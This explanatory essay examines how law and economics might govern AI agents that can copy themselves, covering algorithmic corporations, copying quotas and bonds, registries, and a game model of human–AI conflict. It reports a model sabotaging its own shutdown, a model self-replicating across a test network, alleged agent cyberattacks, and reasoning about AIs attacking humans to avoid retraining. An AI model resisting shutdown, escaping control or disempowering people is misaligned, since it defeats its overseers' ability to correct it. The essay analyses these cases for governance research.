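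A penalty works only if it falls on the right target. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If the twins care only that at least one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything while Betty keeps doing wrong, so the law has to treat them as one.

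Copies of an agent could cooperate or compete, depending on their goals. An agent that wants its users to get help should be satisfied if a copy helps them. But if it wants to be the one who helps, which philosophers call an indexical goal, a copy with the same goal is its competitor. Agents with these two kinds of goal could have identical weights and nearly identical instructions, so a court could not reliably decide how to group copies by comparing their files.

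A little evidence suggests that the existence of copies affects how models behave. In tests by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This fits the idea that models resist shutdown less when a copy will survive. But the warning also made the situation more dramatic, which may itself have increased resistance.

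### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose that AIs act through an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run, so that the law would not have to count the agents themselves. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would name its owners, which would solve the thin problem of tracing an AI's actions to a human.

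Somebody must still be able to tell when the A-corp has acted. At the start, its owner gives one or more AIs a secret digital key that lets them sign contracts and spend the company's money. The AI that manages the company can then issue tokens that give other agents limited permissions. One copy might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the token and wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same copy as yesterday.

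Legally, anything an agent does with a valid token is an act of the A-corp, which can't defend itself by blaming a disobedient copy. If the shipping company put all 20 agents into one A-corp, a victim would have a single defendant that would still exist after the agents stopped running. The owners would normally lose no more than they invested, although courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud or a company with too little money to cover its likely harms.

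The A-corp would also own or rent the computing power. A copy outside the A-corp would have no assets of its own, and sellers of computing power would have reasons to prefer a registered customer they could sue. Arbel and colleagues expect this to discourage agents from sending their weights elsewhere. This arrangement would do less to deter an agent that broke into other people's machines, because it wouldn't need to buy computing power.

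### Would managers admit only copies that share their goals?

An A-corp solves the thick problem only if the agents inside it act together. Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen without any official examining the agents' goals. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs resources, and above all computing power.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and a court can seize them if one of its agents does harm.
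3. If the manager gives broad powers to an agent with other goals, that agent can spend the resources on them, and the manager has no legal remedy.
4. The manager will therefore share full control only with agents that it is confident share its goals.

An exact copy is a good candidate if its goal isn't indexical, meaning the goal doesn't depend on which copy pursues it. A copy with different instructions is riskier. In the article's example, one copy has to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen copy compare taxi prices, and extend that copy's powers as trust grows.

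The argument can be put as a formula. Let G be what the manager gains if the new agent shares its goals, L what it loses otherwise, and q the chance that the goals match. Granting the permission pays if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, or

q > L / (G + L)

The amounts in the next table are invented for illustration.

| Permission | Gain if goals match | Loss if they don't | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
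| Full control of an A-corp with $100,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | 77% |
| A token to spend $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | 33% |
| Full control of an A-corp with $5,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 | 14% |

As predicted, a manager with a lot to lose is careful about giving other agents full control, but it can still give small permissions to agents that probably have other goals. Arbel and colleagues accept this and compare such agents to stock clerks, who do useful work without sharing the founders' vision. An A-corp with only $5,000 is more troubling, because its manager has little reason to be careful with anyone.

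Managers will also make mistakes, since an AI may not know its own goals, let alone another's. Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to correct these mistakes. If two agents with conflicting goals both control an A-corp, each will rush to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company will go bankrupt. The surviving A-corps will tend to be those whose managers chose well. This is plausible in theory, and ordinary companies offer a partial analogy, but nobody has observed an economy of A-corps.

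The argument also depends on the agents benefiting from the A-corp's wealth, even though humans own the company. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take out all the money and close the company. They suggest that owners could instead let successful agents spend some of the money on their own goals, an idea that Salib and Goldstein develop in their work on AI rights.

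### How well does the argument survive the objections?

Arbel and colleagues answer three objections at the end of their article. The first is that they treat software as if it had desires and fears. They reply that an agent only has to behave as if it pursued goals, and need not feel anything when it fails. That is a good answer, but managers would also have to judge other agents' goals fairly well, which is a much stronger assumption.

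The second objection is that an A-corp might help an AI gather resources for a treacherous turn, in which the AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful aims openly. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, agents would acquire resources less visibly, that a court can confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order they profit from.

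This check is weaker than it looks if many A-corps run on the same model. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard to produce because one brain controls both sides. A-corps run by similar agents might be less separate than they appear in the register, and could side with a dangerous A-corp instead of restraining it. Careful admission would then make things worse, because a manager with harmful goals that admits only agents who share them ends up with a more united organisation.

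The third objection is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that human voters could limit the size of A-corps or require developers to train models differently. This answer relies on humans keeping political control, which they might lose if copied agents could vote.

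Earlier in the article, Arbel and colleagues also promise to discuss disputes inside an A-corp, criminals that switch identities, and single catastrophic harms. Their section on objections covers none of the three, although they bear most directly on the argument about admission.

Arbel and colleagues' argument about selection partly addresses internal disputes, because badly run A-corps go bankrupt. Identity-switching is harder to deal with. An agent could empty one A-corp, let it collapse and start again in another, much as a cheater in a repeated game escapes a bad reputation by changing identity. A manager could also put each risky project into a separate A-corp with almost no money. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that registration and starting capital would cost something, and that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries. But the law would have to set those costs high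 enough to deter such schemes, or it would face the same counting problem with companies that it has with agents.

Catastrophes are a problem even when an A-corp is rich. Suppose one with $1 million can earn $200,000 from a project that has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million. The A-corp can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10,000, and the project looks very profitable. Selection wouldn't prevent this either, because 99 in 100 such projects succeed and the A-corps behind them grow.

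### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 with some features of an A-corp. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for ordinary operations. The company would have to cover any harm its agents cause from its own assets. The AI would not become a legal person. The company would hold the rights, duties and property, as iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explains.

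According to La Nación's *Cómo podría cambiar el trabajo en la Argentina*, Federico Sturzenegger, the minister responsible for the bill, has imagined 50 million Argentines alongside 50 million AI agents producing for the whole world, with taxes paid in Argentina. The definition in Article 14 would cover either one automated company with all 50 million agents or 50 million companies with one agent each.

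It is less clear how much human control the bill requires. Lawyers quoted in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said a human administrator would have to oversee operations. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, cited by iProfesional, read the original text as allowing boards made up of AI agents. In August, the leader of the governing party's senators said her bloc would seek to require that humans be responsible for each company. The Senate was still debating the bill afterward.

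In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib restate their proposal and welcome the rule on liability, but object that victims may not be able to use it. The bill has no digital keys or register to connect an agent with its company, so a victim might never find out whom to sue.

### One copy, three legal readings

The A-corp is designed to disregard the copies inside it, but the law could also give each copy its own legal position. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated three ways of doing business with the same copies. The simulation included 16 providers that could plan routes, 16 exact copies of the providers' planning skill, and 8 clients. The clients posted 64 tasks and set aside the payment in advance. The tasks had to compete for only four computing slots.

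- **A new supplier:** the copy becomes an independent business. It owns its skill, takes on tasks and keeps the payment.
- **Licensed capacity:** the copy is extra capacity that belongs to the original provider. A temporary agent without an account does each task and then disappears, and the provider gets paid.
- **A successor:** the copy becomes a new member of the provider's lineage. It inherits the provider's standing commitment to do work, but not the money in its account. Each task creates one duty that the whole lineage shares. The member that does the task gets paid, and the others no longer owe anything.

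| Reading of the copy | Economic participants | How the total arises |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier | 40 | 16 providers + 16 copies + 8 clients |
| Licensed capacity | 24 | 16 providers + 8 clients |
| Successor | 40 | 16 providers + 16 successors + 8 clients |

The licensed version also used 64 temporary agents, which don't count as participants. In all three versions, the agents completed every task by the same routes and at the same times, so someone who watched only the computers could not have told whether the economy had 24 participants or 40.

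The simulation shows only that all three sets of rules are consistent enough to run as software. Gurney and Morstatter state that it shows nothing about incentives, efficiency, equilibrium or realism. Every provider started with an empty account and no task failed, so the simulation did not test what happens when a lineage breaks a shared duty, or when a copy inherits commitments without the money to meet them.

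The differences would matter when a task fails. If the copy is a new supplier, the client has a claim against a business that may own nothing. Under the licence, the duty belonged to a temporary agent that had no account and no longer exists, so a court would need some other rule to make the provider pay. If the copy is a successor, the rest of its lineage still owes the work. This protects the client best, but it also makes agents liable for others in the lineage that they may not control. That liability would effectively deter copies that care about each other's success, like the second pair of twins, but if copies have indexical goals, like Anna and Betty, it would punish one for what the other did.

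## What conditions on copying have been proposed, and could they be enforced?

Liability applies after a copy has done harm, if a court can find somebody to pay. Other proposals would apply earlier, by limiting who may make copies or how many can exist, or by requiring the maker to provide for them. Nobody has tried these conditions on a whole population of AI agents, so the evidence comes from economic models, government limits on human births, and early tests of what agents can do when nothing stops them.

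### A ban on agents copying themselves

In March 2024, AI researchers from China and the West, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on "red lines" for AI development. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

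Such a ban would keep people in charge of which agents reproduce, which matters most for selection and escape. It would do little about wages or total numbers, because a company could still approve a million copies at once. What counts as approval is also unclear. A person who spent ten seconds on each request would need 17 minutes to approve 100 subagents and nearly 28 hours to approve 10,000. In practice, people would approve a whole task in advance and would then have to decide how many copies that approval covers.

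Hanson doubted in 1994 that a ban on copying uploads would last. Without a world government or strong treaties, he argued, some country would allow copying, so a ban elsewhere would only delay it. Even a world government might miss copying hidden with encryption. He also thought delay would do harm. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first uploads that people were free to copy would start with faster hardware and a bigger lead over latecomers, making the change more sudden.

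His argument is weaker against the Beijing rule than against a total ban. A country that lets people copy agents but bars agents from copying themselves gives up little output, so it has less reason to drop the rule when a neighbour does.

### Quotas, and what they should count

Shulman and Bostrom mention reproduction permits, issued under a government quota, as one way to restrict reproduction if people or digital minds could multiply very quickly. A quota could keep benefit claims or votes from growing faster than a state can handle, but only if it limits the right thing.

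A quota has to cover the total number of agents, because a limit per agent would not stop the population from growing. If human couples have one child each, every generation is about half the size of the last. But if every agent may make one copy a year, the population doubles every year, because a copy needs only one parent, gets its own allowance, and doesn't grow old. A thousand agents would become about a million in ten years.

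A quota also has to measure running time rather than the number of copies made. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used about 10,000 agents for a total of at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 agent-years. A quota on new copies would count those agents the same as if each had run for years.

Even then, owners could replace many slow agents with a few fast ones. One copy that thinks at 50 times human speed might do the work of 50 ordinary copies while using a single place in the quota. A limit on computing power would close this gap and be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips. It would suit a state worried about wages or electricity, but it would be less suitable for elections, where a thousand small agents with one vote each would outvote a single large one.

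### What a cap would cost

In the earlier example of an economy with free copying, output is 10 × √(L × R), where L is the number of agents and R, the stock of resources, is 100. Each agent costs 1 to run, and copying stops at 2,500 agents, when the wage has fallen to 1.

Suppose the government allows only 625 agents and auctions a permit for each. The wage, 50 ÷ √L, is then 2. Running an agent still costs 1, so bidders will pay up to 1 for a permit.

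| Agents allowed | Output | Wage | Price of a permit | Permit revenue | Income of resource owners | Output minus running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (no cap) | 5,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 1,600 | 4,000 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 400 | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| 625 | 2,500 | 2 | 1 | 625 | 1,250 | 1,875 |
| 278 | 1,667 | 3 | 2 | 556 | 833 | 1,389 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 4 | 400 | 500 | 900 |

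The cap of 625 agents halves output, from 5,000 to 2,500. But the economy also saves the cost of running 1,875 agents, so the amount left after running costs falls by only a quarter. A looser cap of 1,600 agents reduces the population by 36% but the amount left over by just 4%, because the last agents to join add barely more than they cost to run.

A cap would help people who compete with agents for work, though perhaps not enough. The person in the earlier example needs a wage of 3 to live on. Raising the wage to that level would take a cap of 278, which would reduce what the economy has left after running costs by 44%.

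A cap is a wasteful way to raise money for people without work. The auction at 625 agents raises 625 and leaves resource owners with 1,250. With no cap, a 25% tax on the owners' income would raise the same 625 and leave them with 1,875. This assumes that the tax doesn't shrink the stock of resources, which is true of land but not of machines. A tight cap therefore needs a justification other than revenue, such as wages, elections or safety.

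A government that relied on the revenue might also set the cap at 625 agents just because revenue is highest there. A single company that controlled all the agents would choose the same number.

### Permits that people can sell

The idea of tradable permits for reproduction comes from the economist Kenneth Boulding, who proposed it for human births in 1964. Every girl would receive certificates for about 2.2 children when she grew up, enough to keep the population steady. The certificates would come in units of a tenth of a child, and a woman who bought, inherited or was given ten units could have one more child. Boulding expected the trade to reduce inequality, because rich people would spend their money on certificates and children, while poor people would make money by selling their certificates. No country has adopted the plan.

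Trading would let the most productive agents get the limited places, whereas a lottery might give a place to an agent that nobody wants to hire. Permits for agents could also cover much smaller units than a permit for a tenth of a child. Permits for single agent-hours would work as well for a subagent that runs for a few minutes as for an agent that runs all year.

Fairness is a harder problem. Boulding accepted that if certificates became very expensive, the state might need to help some poor people have children. With agents, the buyers would mostly be companies, and a large one could buy permits to keep rivals out. If all 1,600 permits under the cap are used, they earn 400 in total. A company that owned them all could earn 625 by using only 625 of them, so the rules would have to require owners to give up permits they don't use.

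Hanson wrote that if voters demanded action, politicians should tax uploads and their copies rather than forbid them, and pay the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose out. He noted that, measured by income per copy, this plan would awkwardly tax the poor to pay the relatively rich.

In the example, a tax of 1 per agent has the same effect as a cap of 625, but the two differ when costs change. If the running cost halves, the population grows to 1,111 under the tax but stays at 625 under the cap, and the permit price rises to 1.50. A government should therefore prefer the cap if it fears that the population could reach a dangerous size, and the tax if it mainly wants to limit the cost of its policy.

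### What happened when China limited births

China's one-child policy, which ran nationally from about 1980 to the end of 2015, was the largest attempt to enforce a birth quota. It is weak evidence that quotas reduce births. Women in China had nearly six children on average in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, so most of the fall came before the policy, during a campaign for late marriage and small families. The average then stayed above two for about another decade.

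Many families disobeyed China's one-child policy. From the mid-1980s, it also allowed most rural couples whose first child was a girl to have a second. In 2016, Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy reported that China had about four million more 20-year-olds in 2010 than its records of children born in 1990 implied. They concluded that parents had hidden children and that village officials had often let them. Rich families could pay the fine for breaking the rule, as the film director Zhang Yimou did in 2014, when he paid about $1.2 million.

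China's one-child policy had severe side effects. Doctors performed more than 20 million sterilisations in 1983 alone, many of them under pressure from officials. By the mid-2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105, largely because parents who expected to have few children aborted female fetuses. The 2010 census also found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the quota. They had trouble getting schooling, medical care and legal work because of something their parents had done.

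Some of this would also apply to agents. A fine that the offender can easily afford works as a price for extra copies, and local officials who gain from those copies may not enforce the limit. Limits on quantity can also distort what people produce. Companies allowed only a limited number of agents would choose large, fast ones, much as Chinese parents chose sons when births were limited.

The comparison fails in other ways. Copying an agent takes minutes, so it would be easier to hide than a nine-month pregnancy in a village. But a copy of a frontier model needs a server with several AI chips, whereas a child can grow up on an ordinary farm. A limit set too low would also be easier to correct, because a state could have more agents within a day. When China began to allow every couple two children in 2016, births rose that year but then fell for several years in a row.

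### A bond for each copy's upkeep

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that parents who could reproduce very quickly might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. For AI agents, such a bond would prevent people from creating copies that depend on public money. It could also protect copies from an early death. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to erase digital minds as soon as newer ones can earn more on the same hardware, so many would die young although they could have lived for a very long time.

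The size of the bond depends on how long it must keep the copy running. If a copy costs 1 unit a year to run, a bond of 1 unit covers one year. A bond of 20 units earning 5% interest a year pays for the copy indefinitely.

A smaller bond might be enough if retired minds ran slowly. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested that owners could retire brain emulations at a thousandth of their working speed instead of ending them. If cost falls in proportion to speed, a bond of 0.02, about the cost of running the emulation at full speed for a week, would fund an endless retirement. The outside world would seem to move much faster to the retired mind. Slowing down today's agents may save less money, because their weights take up memory at any speed.

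An upkeep bond wouldn't necessarily keep the number of copies down. If whoever posts the bond keeps the interest until the copy needs the money, posting it costs very little, and the population in the example would still reach nearly 2,500. If they lose the interest, a bond of 20 at 5% adds 1 to the yearly cost of each agent, which has the same effect as a cap of 625. Small firms would also find it harder than large ones to tie up that much money.

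Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, has proposed a bond that would cover the harm an agent causes rather than its upkeep. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes his plan, which has three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent an identifier. The standard level records the agent's function, who is responsible for it, which data it can use and how independently it acts, and gives its deployer some legal protection in return. At the full level, the deployer also agrees in advance on how to settle disputes and posts a surety bond, which pays a victim if the deployer doesn't.

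Private lenders might impose something similar without a law. Hanson thought they could refuse credit to an upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the family as a whole. This would give copies a reason to watch each other, but it wouldn't constrain agents that don't need credit.

### A welfare test before creation

Bostrom and Shulman want a rule against creating minds that would not have adequately good lives. To enforce it, somebody would have to test each mind first. A mind could fail the test because of how others would treat it or because of how it is built. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest an equivalent of child protection services, because an owner could imprison or mistreat a digital mind inside a computer without anyone noticing.

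Testing would cost little per copy, because examiners could study one agent thoroughly and then approve a million exact duplicates. But any mistake would also apply to all of them. If examiners wrongly approve one unhappy mind in 20, they would approve about 50,000 out of a million different unhappy minds. With a million copies of one unhappy mind, there is a 95% chance that they would approve none and a 5% chance that they would approve all of them. A sensible rule might therefore allow a few copies at first and more after examiners had seen how those fared.

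The test would also have to cover the copy's circumstances. An agent that does well as a tutor might be miserable moderating violent videos, even with the same weights. And since it isn't clear whether any present AI is conscious, examiners have nothing reliable to measure. Asking the agent doesn't solve this, because its developer could have trained it to say it is content. Even a perfect test wouldn't solve the other problems of cheap copying, since a billion happy agents could still outvote people or undercut their wages.

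### Registering every copy as it is made

The most detailed plan is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues propose in *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026. A registry would link each agent to a person or company accountable for it. Before the agent acts, software outside its control would check the action against machine-readable legal terms, then allow it, block it or send it to a human.

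Copying would be one of the actions that the software checks. The person responsible decides in advance:

- whether the agent may copy itself, and for what purpose
- how many copies it may make, and how many generations deep
- which models and computers the copies may run on
- how much they may spend, and how long their permission lasts
- whether each round of copying needs further approval

Each copy gets its own entry in the registry, under the agent that made it, before it does anything. It can't receive more authority than that agent has. The software retires the copy when its task is finished. If the person responsible withdraws an agent's authority, all copies descended from it lose theirs too.

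The limit on generations matters because each generation multiplies the possible number of agents. The next table shows the total number of agents, including the original and all its descendants, if each agent makes as many copies as it is allowed.

| Copies per agent | One generation | Two generations | Three generations | Six generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 127 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 19,531 |
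| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 1,111,111 |

Somebody who lets each agent make ten copies may not expect a million agents, but there would be more than a million after six generations if every copy also made ten. After three generations there would be 1,111 agents, and a spending limit of $100 each would let them spend $111,100 in total, so AULA includes limits for the whole group.

Human attention is another limit. If 1,111 agents each sent the person responsible one question a day, and each answer took two minutes, a single day's questions would take 37 hours to answer. Blycha and colleagues would therefore limit the number of questions from the group as a whole. If the group exceeded that limit, the software would narrow the agents' powers or suspend copying until the person caught up. The proposal would also bar an agent from approving requests from copies it had made.

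The design relies on several safeguards in a row. If three checks each miss 10% of illegal acts and their failures are independent, only 0.1% of those acts get past all three. But if the checks all run on the same model, they may miss the same 10%. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this, and would let the terms require that the AI helping with the checks run on a different model from the agent.

No one has yet shown that the system works at scale, and the simulations meant to measure its effect are still to come. A government that adopted the system would depend on whoever maintains its technical standards, currently a company called Nooriam.

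Blycha and colleagues claim that registration would reduce harm in proportion to the share of agents registered. This seems too optimistic. If 95% of agents are registered but most of the dangerous ones are not, the register would prevent much less than 95% of the harm. They are right, though, that starting late would be a problem, because nobody could trace the copies an agent had made before it was registered.

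### Models that run anywhere

Blycha and colleagues admit that AULA can't stop somebody from copying an openly released model onto a computer outside the system. It can only limit what the copy can do, because banks, airlines and other registered parties would refuse to deal with it. As with A-corps, these refusals would do little to stop an agent that steals its computing power.

Agents can already do part of this in tests. Blycha and colleagues cite an Anthropic study from October 2026 in which an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a test network in four out of five trials. Anthropic had made the computers trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would do against defended ones. Each generation of copies also left notes for the next. Copies' success rate at starting the model on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%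 in later generations. The Anthropic team expected that by the end of 2026, models small enough to run on ordinary internet-connected devices would have this ability.

Special hardware could help enforce some conditions. A chip could store an agent's credentials where software can't extract them, and block a robot or vehicle from carrying out forbidden actions. But a copy could still run on the device's main processor, and older devices would lack the chip. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, confines agents to closed environments and can quarantine one that tries to leave. It protects people who install it from their own agents, but someone who wants an unauthorised copy won't install it.

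Enforcement looks more feasible for the largest models than for small ones, because few companies make advanced AI chips and big data centres are hard to hide. A government could limit copies of frontier models by tracking those chips, but this would fail for a model that fits on a home computer.

Stricter limits also make cheating more profitable. Under the cap of 625 agents, an unauthorised copy earns 2 and costs 1, so its owner gains 1 a year. If inspectors find one such copy in ten each year, the fine must be at least 10 to remove the profit. Under a cap of 1,600, the gain is only 0.25, so a fine of 2.50 is enough. Ordinary inspections could therefore enforce a mild limit, but a severe one would need either harsh penalties or very thorough searches.

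### Looking inside private computers

Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers, which would have to be monitored. They propose a digital inspector with full access to a machine. It would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so that the owner and the government could both check how it works.

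This would protect privacy better than a human search, but the inspector would sometimes be wrong. Suppose it examines a billion computers, of which 1,000 are running an unauthorised copy. It detects 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest. It would correctly report 990 computers and wrongly report about a million. If human investigators followed up every report, they would search about 1,000 innocent people's computers for every computer running an unauthorised copy.

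Keeping findings about innocent people secret also doesn't limit what the state may search for. A government could use the same inspectors to look for banned books or criticism of its leaders. Publishing the code would reveal such a change only if people could confirm that the published code was the one in use. Bostrom and Shulman note that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide, which would let careful offenders escape inspections that still exposed honest owners.

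How much enforcement would intrude on privacy depends heavily on which copies a state wants to stop. Inspecting a few thousand data centres would affect few people directly, but looking for small models would mean searching phones and household devices.

### Countries that allow more

If only one country limits copying, it may lose business without changing much. Suppose the example economy consists of two countries with 50 units of resources each. Without limits, each has 1,250 agents and an output of 2,500. If one country allows only about 312 agents, and work can't cross the border, its wage rises to 2 and its output falls to 1,250.

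Most of what agents do can be sent across a border in a fraction of a second, so companies in the country with the cap would hire agents that run in the other country for 1 each. Nobody would then pay for a permit, the wage would fall back to 1, and the total would return to about 2,500 agents, most of them abroad. To avoid this, the country with the cap would have to restrict the use of foreign agents as well as its own.

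The other country would have little reason to help, because it could tax the data centres and the companies that run them. A government that shares Sturzenegger's vision of 50 million agents in Argentina also wants more agents.

Blycha and colleagues argue against strict licensing because they expect it to drive development into countries without it. They would let the parties to each deal decide who is liable and would make registration a condition of doing business with the government. This would give developers less reason to leave, and registered agents might attract customers who want someone they can sue. But the approach works by letting the people who profit from copies decide how many to make, so a country can't use it to enforce a low cap.

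An agreement to limit copying would not need every country at first. If the countries that make advanced chips and host most data centres set the same limit, other countries would have little hardware with which to undercut them. Those countries would get more hardware over time, because a limit that raises agents' earnings also makes it more profitable to build chip factories elsewhere.

### What the law covers in late 2026

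Several laws touch on self-copying, but mostly indirectly. The introductory text of the European Union's AI Act lists models that make copies of themselves among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks, but it does not limit the number of copies.

The Act also provides for a public database of high-risk systems, where developers must register themselves and their systems. Blycha and colleagues point out that the database records that a system exists but doesn't control what the system does, and that it probably misses most agents. A single entry could cover a system whether it has ten running instances or ten million.

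In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. That would cover somebody who sends an agent to install copies on other people's machines. It is less clear whom to prosecute if an agent does this without instructions. The order's section on frontier models explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and Blycha and colleagues argue that registering a deployed agent is different from licensing a model in any case.

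California requires developers of frontier models to report serious incidents, including a loss of control that kills or injures someone. An agent that copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody would not meet that description. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face, claiming that the company tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case may show how far existing law can hold a developer responsible for what its agents do together, but any ruling would come after the harm.

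The definition of an automated company in Argentina's bill doesn't address whether the company's agents may copy themselves. The company would presumably be liable for copies it runs, but it's less clear whether it would be liable for a copy that left its servers.

Digital identity laws could eventually provide a basis for registration. Blycha and colleagues say that no such law now in force covers AI agents. A bill presented to Vietnam's National Assembly in October 2026 would extend electronic identity to software.

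Private rights may currently be a stronger restraint than any of these laws. A developer that keeps its weights secret decides who can run its model and what they pay. Bostrom and Shulman think this control might have to continue even if digital minds gain rights. If an instance could freely sell the valuable software it consists of, companies would have less reason to pay for training it. A developer that releases a model openly gives up most of this control.

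### Drastic rules, or prices?

In his 2012 talk, Hanson called it a robust prediction that wages would fall if factories could quickly produce machines able to replace people in most jobs, and said that "only very draconian intervention globally could stop" this. The example with two countries supports his claim that the intervention would have to be global, at least for work that agents can do remotely. However, only the tighter limits would be draconian. A cap of 1,600 agents gives people little reason to cheat, but it raises the wage by only a quarter.

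*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AI agents legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive people or escape. A reader objected that agents with rights would multiply until humans had lost most of their wealth and power. Barnett replied that human population growth raises the same problem more slowly. At 1% a year, the human population would grow by a factor of 10⁴³ in 10,000 years. He accepted that a cap on both humans and AIs could work, but thought secure property rights could also limit growth, because as resources ran short their prices would rise until adding another agent was no longer worthwhile.

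Prices also stop copying in the example without a cap, but only once the wage has fallen to the running cost. Prices prevent owners from making copies that can't pay for themselves, but they don't protect anyone who lives on a wage. Barnett's claim is about unprofitable copies and Hanson's is about wages, so both can be right.

Prices also work only if whoever makes a copy pays all its costs. The reader who had objected to Barnett's proposal doubted this, because much of the long-term cost of a new agent may fall on the rest of society. People who make copies take the cost of chips and electricity into account because they have to buy them. But they don't pay for the effects on others when a copy votes, claims a public benefit or helps push an unsafe population past its threshold.

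A state could add some of those costs to the price of copying. It could demand a bond against harm, tax each agent-hour, or make a copy share its creator's vote. Barnett's approach would then need conditions on copying, though milder ones than a ban. The approach would fail where nobody can estimate the cost in advance. If the tax is slightly too low, there will be a few too many agents, which does little damage if they only affect wages. But if the population can become dangerous above a certain size, the same small error could do great harm, and a fixed limit on the number of agents would be safer than a price.

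## Could conditions on copying keep humans and AI agents at peace?

A government can tax agents or limit their numbers only while it can overpower those that refuse. Agents that might win a fight could resist a limit on copying, and people who saw the number of agents growing might want to attack while humans were still stronger. No such conflict has happened, so the arguments rest on game theory and comparisons with human groups and states.

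### Why each side would attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model a conflict between humans and AIs that are about as capable as people but have at least partly different goals. These AIs have "moderate power", meaning they could win a fight but would risk losing everything. Under current law, they are their owners' property. An owner gains by replacing or retraining an AI whose goals don't fit, and the police and courts would back the owner. Being replaced or retrained would stop the AI from achieving its current goals, so it has a reason to act first.

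In the model, each side can either attack or ignore the other. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them, and AIs attack by permanently disempowering humans.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans get 1,000, AIs get 1,000 | Humans get 5,000, AIs get 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | Humans get 0, AIs get 5,000 | Humans get 3,000, AIs get 3,000 |

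This is a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different order would produce a different game.

Threatening the AIs with penalties wouldn't help, because they already expect to lose everything. A right not to be deleted might not help either, because whatever the AIs gain from it comes out of what humans could have gained from the AIs' work. Suppose attacking a side that doesn't fight back brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would then have 3,999 to share with AIs that obeyed them. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obeying to fighting, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, which is more than the 3,999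 available.

### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them or their property (tort claims). A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it, and perhaps nobody to sue. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. Property rights would let an AI keep what it earned, and tort claims would stop people from forcing a bargain on it by threatening to destroy it.

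In the model, each side earns 3 points per deal, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would bring.

This sum treats a point in the distant future as equal to a point today. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just require more deals, but sometimes no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth D times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − D), which reaches 5,000 only if D is at least 0.9994. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, that takes at least 176 deals a year. A large economy could easily manage this if humans and AIs kept having something to sell each other.

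The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000 points, even if the attacker has already earned thousands from trade. If the attacker could keep those earnings, only the loss of future deals would deter it.

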